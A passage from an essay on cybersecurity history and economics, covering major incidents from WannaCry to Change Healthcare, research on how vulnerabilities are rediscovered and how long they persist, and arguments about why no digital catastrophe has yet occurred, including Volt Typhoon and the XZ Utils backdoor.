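| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | $4.4 million ransom; fuel shortages | Five days until restart | No, stolen password |
| Irish health service, May 2021 | About €100 million | Four months | No, malicious email attachment |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | $1.6 billion at first estimate, about $3 billion later | Weeks for the main services, months for the rest | No, stolen password |

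**WannaCry** was a ransomware worm that used a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had written an exploit for the flaw, which unknown hackers then published. Microsoft had released a patch in March that protected many machines, but owners of Windows XP, which it no longer supported, got one only after the attack. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact a certain web address before doing any damage, and he registered that address. This ended the outbreak because the attackers had programmed the worm to shut down if the address answered.

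**NotPetya** came six weeks later. Attackers whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and used it to spread a worm to companies that installed the updates. The worm looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom could not recover the files. Coburn (2019) counts more than 2,000 infections in organisations across 65 countries.

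The worm used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. One unpatched computer could therefore bring down a network of patched ones. Maersk's systems were down for ten days, which cost the company about $300 million, according to MoneyWeek's *Companies must wake up to the dangers of cyber crime*. Maersk rebuilt its directory of users and machines from a copy in Ghana that survived only because a power cut had taken it offline.

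The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Researchers at RAND gave a range from $3 billion to $57 billion, while Clayton thought that WannaCry and NotPetya together had cost perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. Clayton had some reason for caution, because first estimates can be too high. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, cut its estimate of its losses from malware from $255 million to $84 million. First estimates can also be too low, as with Change Healthcare.

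**Equifax** keeps credit records on most American adults. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, patched a serious flaw. Equifax told its staff to install the patch, but they missed a website where customers could dispute errors in their records. Intruders got in through that site in May and stayed for 76 days. Equifax had equipment to inspect traffic for signs of theft, but it could not read encrypted traffic because a certificate had expired months earlier. Staff noticed the intruders soon after renewing the certificate.

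Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals got into the company's network with a stolen password and locked computers in its business offices. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations in several states. It paid a ransom, and the US Justice Department later recovered about half its value.

In Ireland, criminals spent eight weeks inside the national health service's network before encrypting its data. Hospitals went back to paper and postponed many appointments. The gang handed over the decryption key for free after six days, but recovery still took four months because staff had to unlock, clean and check thousands of machines.

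Change Healthcare handles insurance claims for a large share of American medicine. When a ransomware attack took its systems offline, many clinics and pharmacies could not get paid. Change paid a ransom of about $22 million, but billions of dollars in advances from its parent company, UnitedHealth, kept many clinics open.

Half of these cases involved no missing patch, which isn't unusual. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability. Vulnerabilities were the most common way in, but perfect patching would still have left open the entry points used in most breaches.

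Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches. Victims have become better at coping with it, since 69% refused to pay and the median payment was $139,875 (Security Point Break, *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR*, 2026).

### Deaths, stolen data and spies

Totals of financial losses don't include the people who die because a hospital's computers are down. It is also hard to prove that an outage caused a particular death. In 2020 ransomware closed the emergency department of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, so an ambulance took a woman to another city. She died, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. In 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed the results of a patient who died. The hospital trust later named the delay as one of several factors in the death.

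In 2023, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021. They compared patients who were already in a hospital when ransomware struck it with patients admitted at other times. The full number of deaths is higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients and other countries, but it would have to be many times higher to approach the number caused by ordinary medical error.

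Stolen personal data does a different kind of harm, because nobody can undo it. A bank can replace a card number in a few days, but the people in the Equifax files can't change their dates of birth, and few will ever change their Social Security numbers. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had copied the personnel and security-clearance files of some 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Most experts blame China. The files list relatives, debts and foreign friends, and will be useful to a spy agency for as long as the people in them live.

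Spies also stay hidden for longer than thieves, who have to reveal themselves to get paid. Intruders were inside the Starwood hotels' reservation system for four years before anyone noticed in 2018. In March 2020, Russian spies began sending a backdoor to customers of the software company SolarWinds, hidden in an ordinary update. About 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments, and nobody found it until December.

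Estimates of the cost of industrial espionage are close to worthless. Clayton found no compelling evidence on the losses, and Lukosiute and colleagues leave stolen designs and secrets out of their total because victims often can't tell what the thieves took or how they will use it. The losses could be small compared with those from fraud, or they could exceed everything else in this section.

### Chronic failure and digital catastrophe

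A *chronic failure* is steady harm, such as road accidents, that a society bears and recovers from without removing its cause. A *digital catastrophe* is a failure of computer systems that cripples at least one whole country for months.

By that standard, all six events in the table are chronic failures. WannaCry was widespread but brief. The Colonial Pipeline attack affected one region for about a week. The Equifax breach hurt many people slightly but didn't shut anything down. The Change Healthcare disruption lasted for months, but most American patients still got treatment.

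Two attacks came closer to the line. NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries, airports and power companies on the same day, which is about as broad as an attack within one country can be, but most of them were working again within days or weeks. The Irish attack disrupted the health service across the whole country for months, but banks, trains and the electricity supply kept running. No attack so far has disrupted as many sectors as NotPetya for as long as the Irish attack did.

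In one scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, a hypothetical attack on the world's payment systems costs $3.5 trillion over five years, about 350 times the usual figure for NotPetya. Johansmeyer, who cites the scenario, doubts that such extrapolations are very credible when the recorded events are so much smaller.

Espionage fits the definition of chronic failure less well, because a stolen secret can't be made secret again. The record of harm from espionage also omits what the intruders could have done with their access. The spies who got in through a compromised SolarWinds software update mostly read email, but NotPetya had earlier arrived the same way and destroyed data on the machines it reached.

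## Does patching make software safer over time?

Harm on this scale is easier to accept if each repair leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find, and the iterative view depends on this. If programmers add new flaws as fast as they fix old ones, decades of patching have kept the internet running without making it any safer. In *Cyber Insecurity and Cyber Libertarianism*, Vardi suspects that this has happened, judging by the number of breaches in the news. But breach counts are a poor measure of software safety, because they also depend on the number of attackers, and many breaches begin with a stolen password. Several researchers have tried to count the flaws directly.

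### When fixing a flaw is worth it

In 2004, Rescorla used a simple comparison in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* to argue that routinely finding and publishing flaws might do more harm than good.

Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a certain vulnerability. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. If the researcher keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

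*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

- *p* is the probability that an attacker would later find the flaw independently.
- *S* is the harm attackers do while they alone know about it.
- *P* is the harm attackers do after the flaw becomes public, to machines without the patch.

The left side is the expected cost of silence, and the right side is the cost of reporting. If secret attacks would do $2 million of harm and public ones $10 million, the expected cost of silence is *p* × $12 million and the cost of reporting is $10 million, so reporting is cheaper only if *p* is above 83%.

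Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Rescorla inferred it from the rate at which people find flaws. If a program contains a vast number of flaws and people come across them in random order, the chance that anyone finds a particular one again is tiny. If the number is small enough for *p* to matter, fixing flaws should leave noticeably fewer to find, so people should find them less often as the program ages.

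Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He tracked four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), each with 39 to 111 flaws, and found no statistically significant fall in any of them. He also dated 1,391 flaws by when they first appeared in a product. Of those introduced from 1997 to 2000, only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws gave a half-life of roughly three years, but this exaggerates the decline, because a program released recently can't have old flaws.

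Even with that half-life, Rescorla doubted that disclosure was worthwhile. Even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, silence postpones the harm, and people generally prefer harm to come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected delay reduces the harm from silence by 11%, so secret attacks would have to increase total harm by at least 12% for disclosure to be the better choice. At 12% a year, they would have to increase it by 52%. Rescorla thought both unlikely, because defenders tend to notice widespread attacks quickly.

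The data only weakly support such a strong conclusion. With only a few dozen flaws per program, a real decline could easily go undetected, and Rescorla claims only that the evidence doesn't rule out a constant rate. The comparison has also changed since 2004, because most browsers and phones now update themselves, and Rescorla noted that automatic patching would reduce *P*. *S* is not always small either, since a worm as fast as Slammer that used a zero-day could do most of its damage before anyone had written a patch.

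Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) objected to the low value of *p* on a cryptography mailing list, arguing from long experience that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that needed more study. No one studied it on a large scale for another thirteen years.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that one group of specialists had privately collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, the flaws behind them stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.8% of the flaws in a typical year and 40% over the whole fourteen years.

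In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties had separately reported the same flaw to a software maker. They found duplicate reports for 12.7% of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. Their first version had put the figure at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier soon acknowledged mistakes in that version, including duplicates in Chrome's records that came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

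Even the corrected rates are well above RAND's, especially in the first few months:

| Share of flaws that someone else also found | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Most of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. The RAND collection contains flaws that skilled people chose because they made good weapons, and a match counts only if the flaw later became public. The other study covers flaws that people reported to the maker, often after searching the same popular program with the same free tools, and any second report counts as a match. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation. It received duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those at the next level of severity.

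Both methods also miss some cases. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the patch came out, since few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. OpenSSL's records list only one of the two groups that found Heartbleed. Ablon and Bogart could not see flaws that a rival spy agency had also found and kept secret.

Simon was therefore right about easy flaws, and Rescorla was closer to the truth about hard ones. By Rescorla's formula, with RAND's 40%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if secret attacks would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as public ones. Patching one deeply hidden flaw does little to stop an attacker who can find another. So the case for patching depends mainly on whether the number of flaws in the software falls.

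### Does the stock shrink?

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's result with better data. The ICAT index often fails to record that older versions of a program also contain a flaw, which makes the flaw look newer than it is. They instead studied one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers keep a public record of every change to the code. For each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, they searched old versions to find when the faulty code first appeared.

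Ozment and Schechter found that 62% of the flaws were already there when the study began. Code from before the study also made up 61% of the lines in the final version, so the high share of old flaws does not mean the old code was worse. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimate that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end.

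The stock of old flaws did shrink, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because its developers care about security more than most. And a fall in reports could mean only that fewer people were looking, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge they could not rule out. Reports can also rise while software gets safer, as happened after Heartbleed, when OpenSSL's developers searched their code much harder and found dozens more flaws.

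Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Their data included 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both programs. Some of that fall is only apparent, because nobody has had time to find all the flaws in the latest versions, but the trend is too long for that to explain all of it.

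They also looked at the code added in each version and found no steady improvement. Some versions introduced many flaws and others hardly any. Both programs became safer because people kept removing flaws from the old code, even though programmers kept making mistakes in the new code, often of the same kinds.

Flaws also last a long time in most projects. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni et al., 2023) found that half of the flaws it studied went unfixed for more than a year. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack et al., 2022) put the average lifetime in large open-source projects at over four years, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the code Chrome is based on, to about seven in OpenSSL. The average age of the flaws that developers fix has been rising, largely because the code is getting older.

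These lifetimes determine how many flaws a program carries. If developers add *b* flaws a year, and each survives for *L* years on average, the stock settles at

*b* × *L*

A project that adds 100 flaws a year, each lasting four years, will always contain about 400, even if its developers fix every flaw on the day they hear of it. They can reduce that number by finding flaws sooner or by adding fewer. OpenBSD improved partly because its developers left most of the old code alone. A company that rewrites its product every year could patch just as diligently without reducing its number of flaws.

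### Removing a whole class of flaws

In *Security Mindset*, a security tester who writes as elspood gives an example of patching without reducing *b*. An organisation hired elspood to attack its website once a year, and every year elspood reported the same flaw. The site displayed text typed by one visitor to others without marking it as text, so an attacker could type in a small program and the next visitor's browser would run it.

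The proper fix is to encode everything the site displays, so that browsers always treat it as text. The organisation's programmers instead wrote a filter that recognised the attack in elspood's last report. The following year elspood changed the attack slightly and got past the filter, so the programmers made it more complicated. Each repair worked against the attack that had prompted it, but after several years the site still had the same vulnerability.

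But elspood thinks such failures can be useful. The software industry needed many examples of this flaw before people understood the right fix, and one more failed filter may finally persuade somebody to stop writing filters. This supports the iterative view, although the solution came only after a long run of failures. After years of work, elspood found ways to make it impossible for programmers to introduce roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications, but found no method that would work on a large scale for the rest.

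Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, is the best-documented success. Most of its serious flaws used to be *memory-safety* flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind. In the older languages C and C++, programmers must prevent these mistakes themselves, while newer languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent nearly all of them automatically.

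Around 2019 Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code and left most of the old code as it was. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most of the new code was in a memory-safe language. By Google's count, Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025.

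This worked even though much of the old code was still there. Google's engineers explain that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. Using the flaw lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, the engineers estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Once programmers were adding far fewer memory-safety flaws, ordinary patching was enough to reduce the number that remained, though it would probably have achieved much less without that drop in new flaws.

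In November 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. Its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage because people have had less time to search the newer code, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

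The safer languages don't prevent mistakes in a program's rules. An airline could rewrite its booking system in Rust and still let passengers change their tickets after boarding. The switch to these languages also took a long time. The Morris worm exploited a memory-safety flaw in 1988, about three decades before Google shifted Android development toward safer languages.

### Where repairs don't arrive

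OpenBSD, Firefox and Android still have developers maintaining them, but many products in use do not. In April 2024 a researcher published a flaw in several D-Link file-storage devices for homes and small offices. D-Link had stopped supporting them, so it issued no patch and advised owners to replace them. The researcher counted about 92,000 on the internet, although other scans found only several thousand. Attackers started using the flaw within days. For a device like this, *L* is limited only by how long its owner keeps it.

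Old software can be a problem even when a safer version exists. Microsoft ended routine free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when about two in five Windows computers were still running it, according to StatCounter, a firm that measures web traffic. Owners could sign up for another year of patches or move to Windows 11, but many older machines don't meet Windows 11's official requirements.

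Shared components are even harder to patch, because owners may not know their software contains them. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log events, such as failed logins. From 2013 it had a feature that looked for certain web addresses in the text it was logging, and could fetch a program from such an address and run it. An attacker only had to get the right text into a log, which on some servers for the game Minecraft meant typing it into the chat. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, and the Log4j team released a patch in December. The first patch was incomplete, and the team issued several more over the following weeks.

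Google's researchers found that more than 35,000 Java packages, about 8% of those in the main public collection, depended on the faulty versions of Log4j. Over 80% of these depended on it indirectly, through other packages, often with Log4j five levels down. The owner of such a program usually has to wait for each supplier in the chain to update its own part.

Several security companies have measured how far the repair got, and their figures look contradictory until one sees what each of them counted:

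- Tenable, which scans its customers' networks, found that the share of machines with the flaw fell from 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% in October 2022. But 72% of organisations still had at least one such machine. On 29% of the affected machines the flaw had come back after a full repair, for instance because someone had installed other software that contained the old library.
- Veracode examined about 38,000 applications in late 2023 and reported that 38% used a vulnerable version of Log4j. Only 2.8% had the famous flaw. Most of the others used a much older version with different flaws, which its developers had stopped supporting in 2015.
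- Sonatype, which runs the main public collection of Java packages, found that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were still of vulnerable versions. That was some 40 million downloads in a year, four years after safe versions became available. Many were probably automatic, by systems that nobody had told to use a newer one.

Most machines therefore got the patch within a year, while most organisations still had a gap somewhere. The first figure matters more to a company that wants to limit its average losses, and the second to an intruder who needs only one way in.

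A US government review board concluded in July 2022 that Log4j was an "endemic vulnerability" and that unpatched copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it reported that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

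## Why has no digital catastrophe happened so far?

Security experts have been predicting a digital catastrophe for decades. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who worked for many years at Bell Labs and AT&T, has made the fullest case that society can live with insecure systems. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he imagines a Martian who arrives, reads the news and concludes that computer security is in crisis. The Martian would have concluded the same ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Odlyzko asks why none of the predicted disasters has happened and why the world is doing as well as it is.

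Odlyzko develops his answer in a longer 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, which Lewis (2020) includes as a foreword in *Critical Infrastructure Protection in Homeland Security*. Odlyzko used to complain about accountants who wouldn't pay for better security, but he now thinks they were right. Companies mostly made minor patches and never rebuilt their systems. He calls this the "muddle-through" approach and considers it good enough, though not necessarily the best.

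Part of Odlyzko's evidence is that people left a lot of cheap protection unused. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a small device. His employer had it in the 1990s and then dropped it, and most companies didn't adopt it at all that decade. They adopted it later, when attacks had increased and mobile phones had made it less of a nuisance. If the danger had been as great as the experts said, the long delay should have led to disaster.

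The delay suggests that defenders had protection in reserve, which helps as long as attacks get worse slowly enough for people to respond. But it may also mean that the people tallying the harm missed some of it. Schneier (2019) shared the essay on a popular security blog in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, and one reader objected that security is a public good. A company that saves money on security leaves much of the damage to its customers and to strangers.

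### Defences from the physical world

Odlyzko's main explanation is that the internet is part of the wider world. Most of what people do online involves banks, employers, courts and other institutions, which can check it and often reverse it. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace an independent realm that neither needed nor wanted governments. If he had been right, Odlyzko argues, anyone who stole a password or broke a cipher could have done unlimited damage.

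Faxed signatures are his favourite example. Anyone with scissors and glue can forge one, yet businesses relied on them for decades. A forgery seldom did serious harm, because a deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers that the forger didn't control. Similarly, criminals steal card numbers by the tens of millions, but a stolen number sells for only about a dollar, because banks know their customers' habits and block payments that don't fit them.

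Two thefts that American investigators attribute to North Korea show how much such checks matter. In 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of $951 million from its account in New York. Other banks stopped most of the money, some of it because of a spelling mistake, and the thieves got away with $81 million. In 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from an exchange called Bybit, and no bank could reverse the transfer.

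The spelling mistake illustrates another of Odlyzko's points, that attackers are fallible. A large crime usually needs accomplices, for instance to launder the money, and every recruit is another person who might do something stupid. Odlyzko admits that we mostly hear about the criminals who get caught, which makes criminals look more foolish than they are. He thinks the cleverest ones mostly stay close to the limits of the law because it is safer and more comfortable. That is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the criminals who escape notice.

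Intruders also leave traces. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers were highly skilled, but Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that experts had linked it to the United States and Israel by its coding style, its variable names and its similarity to other programs. The makers also let it escape from the Iranian site onto other computers. These traces did not prevent the damage to the centrifuges. Traces deter an attacker only if the attacker fears how the victim might respond to them.

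Odlyzko's most provocative claim is that messy code can help security. Programmers blame tangled "spaghetti" code for many vulnerabilities. Odlyzko agrees, but thinks it also obstructs intruders, who have to find their way around a system they don't understand and often break something in the process. So he advises engineers to "build dirty" by disguising the code that runs on their machines, changing the disguise from time to time, and adding many overlapping logs and checks.

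There is little evidence that tangled code protects systems from attack. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that an attacker who wanted to change votes across the United States would need access to hundreds of different election systems, and somebody would almost certainly notice. But that protection comes from the variety of systems, each of which could have tidy code. Tangled code also hides flaws from the people who ought to fix them. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the security specialist Dan Geer cites research suggesting that the code programmers reuse most is also the most likely to be complex enough to conceal a way in.

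The case for slowing things down is better. Odlyzko observes that the internet is both useful and dangerous because it makes actions cheaper, faster and wider in reach. People can protect themselves by making the riskiest steps slow again. For example, experts found faults in every electronic voting system in use, so many places moved to machines that also produce a paper record officials can check afterwards. Paper ballots have a long history of fraud too, but changing thousands of them takes many people. Similarly, some routers accept certain changes only if someone presses a button on the device, which a remote attacker can't do.

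If everything else fails, a victim with good backups can wipe the machines and start again. In a 2019 essay, Odlyzko warned that backups help only if the attacker can't alter them, and suggested storing them on discs that a computer can write to only once. He told Communications of the ACM that engineers can't prove a giant operating system is free of flaws, but can prove this for a small system that runs backups. Maersk was less careful, and its recovery from NotPetya depended on a copy that a power cut had protected by chance.

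### Expecting a "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Odlyzko expects at least one disaster despite these protections. He said in the same interview that there will surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", and he makes the same prediction in his essay's conclusion, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019).

He can believe this and still call cybersecurity unimportant because he compares the harm from cyberattacks with the harm from other causes. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year. No cyberattack has hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. In 1859 a solar storm knocked out telegraphs in many places. Another storm of that size is bound to come, and today it would do trillions of dollars in damage.

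A damaged power grid or computer network needs much the same repairs whether a storm or an enemy caused the damage. Odlyzko therefore wants governments to concentrate on general resilience, and businesses to deal with everyday crime and keep good backups. This is sensible advice, but unlike storms, ransomware gangs often choose the worst moment to attack and look for their victims' backups.

### Why most people escape attack

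Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, the critics of cybercrime surveys, studied a smaller version of this puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most people ignore much of the security advice they receive, yet most come to no harm in a given year. This is hard to reconcile with the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

The saying would be right if every user faced a determined attacker who tried every possible method. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, points out that there aren't enough attackers for that. If two million criminals shared two billion internet users, each would have a thousand users to deal with. They have to choose, and those who want money need attacks that pay on average:

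*p* × *G* > *C*

- *p* is the probability that an attack on one user succeeds and yields money.
- *G* is the amount the thief then keeps.
- *C* is the cost of attacking one user, whether or not it works.

Take Florêncio and Herley's example of a person whose dog's name is enough to open a bank account. A thief who learned the name could empty the account, which makes the account look hopelessly insecure. But the thief doesn't know in advance which people these are, and finding out the names of a million dogs is a lot of work. The invented figures below compare this attack with a fraudulent email sent to the same million people:

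| | Finding out dogs' names | Fraudulent email |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per user | $1 | $0.0001 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Successes | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 10 (1 in 100,000) |
| Kept per success | $2,000 | $500 |
| Total gain | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | Loss of $800,000 | Profit of $4,900 |

The first attack loses money even though it succeeds ten times as often and takes more from each victim. The second is profitable because its cost hardly rises with the number of targets. Herley calls such attacks scalable, and they are the ones everyone has to guard against. But they fall into a few types, and an attack on millions of people is hard to hide from defenders.

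A thief could also try to pick out the good targets first. Suppose a more elaborate fraud takes hours of work and costs $100 per attempt. If each success brings in $2,000, the thief needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. If one user in 10,000 is a good target, a million users include 100 of them. To find them, the thief needs a visible sign, such as a job or a postcode. Even if all 100 good targets show the sign, the thief breaks even only if no more than 1,900 of the other 999,900 users show it too. So the sign has to be about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else.

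That is a very demanding test. By the figures Herley cites, a mammogram flags 94% of cancers and wrongly flags 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of about 14.5. Doctors had decades of data to learn from, but a thief has to find victims first to get the data needed to identify more.

Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that targeted attacks need wealth to be visible and concentrated among a few victims. This fits ransomware gangs, which can easily spot rich companies by looking up their revenue before attacking.

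Thieves then have to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. According to Herley, this means that theft is limited mainly by how many mules thieves can recruit, and stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balance.

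This explains everyday safety very well, but it depends on the cost of labour. If finding out a dog's name cost ten cents, the first attack in the table would make a profit of $100,000. The explanation also applies only to attackers who want money. Hackers once spent several hours breaking into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices, though Herley doubts that anyone could have made much money from it.

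### Reasons to hold back

Most attackers don't want to destroy the system they exploit. Odlyzko compares the successful ones to the viruses behind the common cold, which spread widely because they do their hosts little harm. Ransomware gangs often give expert help to victims who have paid but can't unlock their files, because future victims will pay only if they expect to get their data back. Spies typically use a tiny part of what they could take, to avoid suspicion.

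Terrorists do want to cause harm, but Odlyzko thinks few of them have the skills for a cyberattack, and that a blackout sends a weaker message than a bomb. One of Schneier's readers also made the point about blackouts, using the example of a man whose beer has gone warm in a power cut. The man blames the electricity company and wouldn't believe a television report that terrorists were responsible.

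Some governments have the skills, the money and occasionally a motive to cause a digital catastrophe. Odlyzko leaves deterring them to other governments, which can threaten to retaliate. Another reader thought fear of retaliation fully explained why nobody has launched a very large attack.

Deterrence is hard to prove, because catastrophic cyberattacks would also be absent if they were too difficult to carry out. Russia's conflict with Ukraine offers a rough test, since Russia has shown little restraint there. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored power within about six hours by operating the switches by hand. Since 2022, Russia has done far more lasting damage to the Ukrainian grid with missiles and drones. This suggests that a long blackout is hard to cause through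 computers alone, and that this difficulty, as well as deterrence, has helped prevent a catastrophe.

### Volt Typhoon

A state that holds back from attacking may still have access to another country's infrastructure and be saving it until needed, as one of Schneier's readers warned in March 2019. Another reader replied that attacks were uncommon even between enemies in open conflict, which suggested that such access was rare.

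The first reader had the stronger argument. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several allies warned in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of organisations that run communications, energy, transport and water in the United States, including Guam. The hackers had kept some of this access for at least five years, so they were probably already inside when the two readers argued.

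Once inside, the hackers did little beyond studying the networks and returning occasionally to steal current passwords. In one case they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt services rather than doing ordinary spying. CISA (2024) repeated in a fact sheet for executives that the disruption would come during a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, link the preparations more specifically to a conflict over Taiwan. China denies the accusation.

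Exposure didn't end Volt Typhoon's campaign. Around the start of 2024, the US government broke up a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its activity. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports that researchers have since traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The group replaced the router network with Silent Train, a network of hijacked devices that the hackers swap rapidly. They have used Silent Train to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*.

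Most of the protections described so far did little here. The hackers weren't after money, so the economics of fraud didn't apply. They left few traces because they mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on the machines. The power stayed on during those years at least partly because the Chinese government had no reason to cut it, and a war could quickly change that.

This doesn't refute Odlyzko, whose essay mentions spies who take control of systems for later attacks and says that governments must deal with them. Access to a network is also not the same as the power to cripple a country for months, and the Ukrainian blackouts give reason to doubt that one leads to the other. But nobody has seen a state use access on this scale all at once, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence about what would happen if one did.

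### A backdoor found by chance

In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund was measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Linux. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Someone had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on a great many servers.

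The culprit, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years doing useful work for XZ Utils. A single volunteer maintained the project, and several other accounts, possibly run by the same people as Jia Tan's, had pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released the first version with the backdoor in February 2024. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

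When Freund published his discovery on 29 March, the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux and a few versions that adopt new software very quickly. Most of those affected could go back to an older version of XZ Utils. Without his discovery, the backdoor would probably have spread within months to the versions that companies run on their servers.

Odlyzko could fairly claim the discovery of the xz backdoor as a success. The attacker's mistake left a trace, which an outsider could follow because the code was public. But the discovery depended on one engineer, Andres Freund, choosing to investigate a half-second delay. The disorder that Odlyzko recommends had also helped the attacker hide the backdoor among test files and build scripts that hardly anyone reads. It is also unclear whether Freund prevented a catastrophe, because if Jia Tan worked for a spy agency, as many experts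 suspect, the agency might have used the backdoor sparingly for years.

In 2017, an attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia could have killed people. Intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety system that shuts the plant down before an explosion or a gas leak. They made an error, the system shut the plant down, and investigators eventually found the software. A reader of Schneier's blog cited Triton against Odlyzko, arguing that every attack of this kind carries some chance of disaster, even if the last one did no great damage. Schneier similarly worries that as computers control more physical machines, bad security will lead to deaths as well as lost data.

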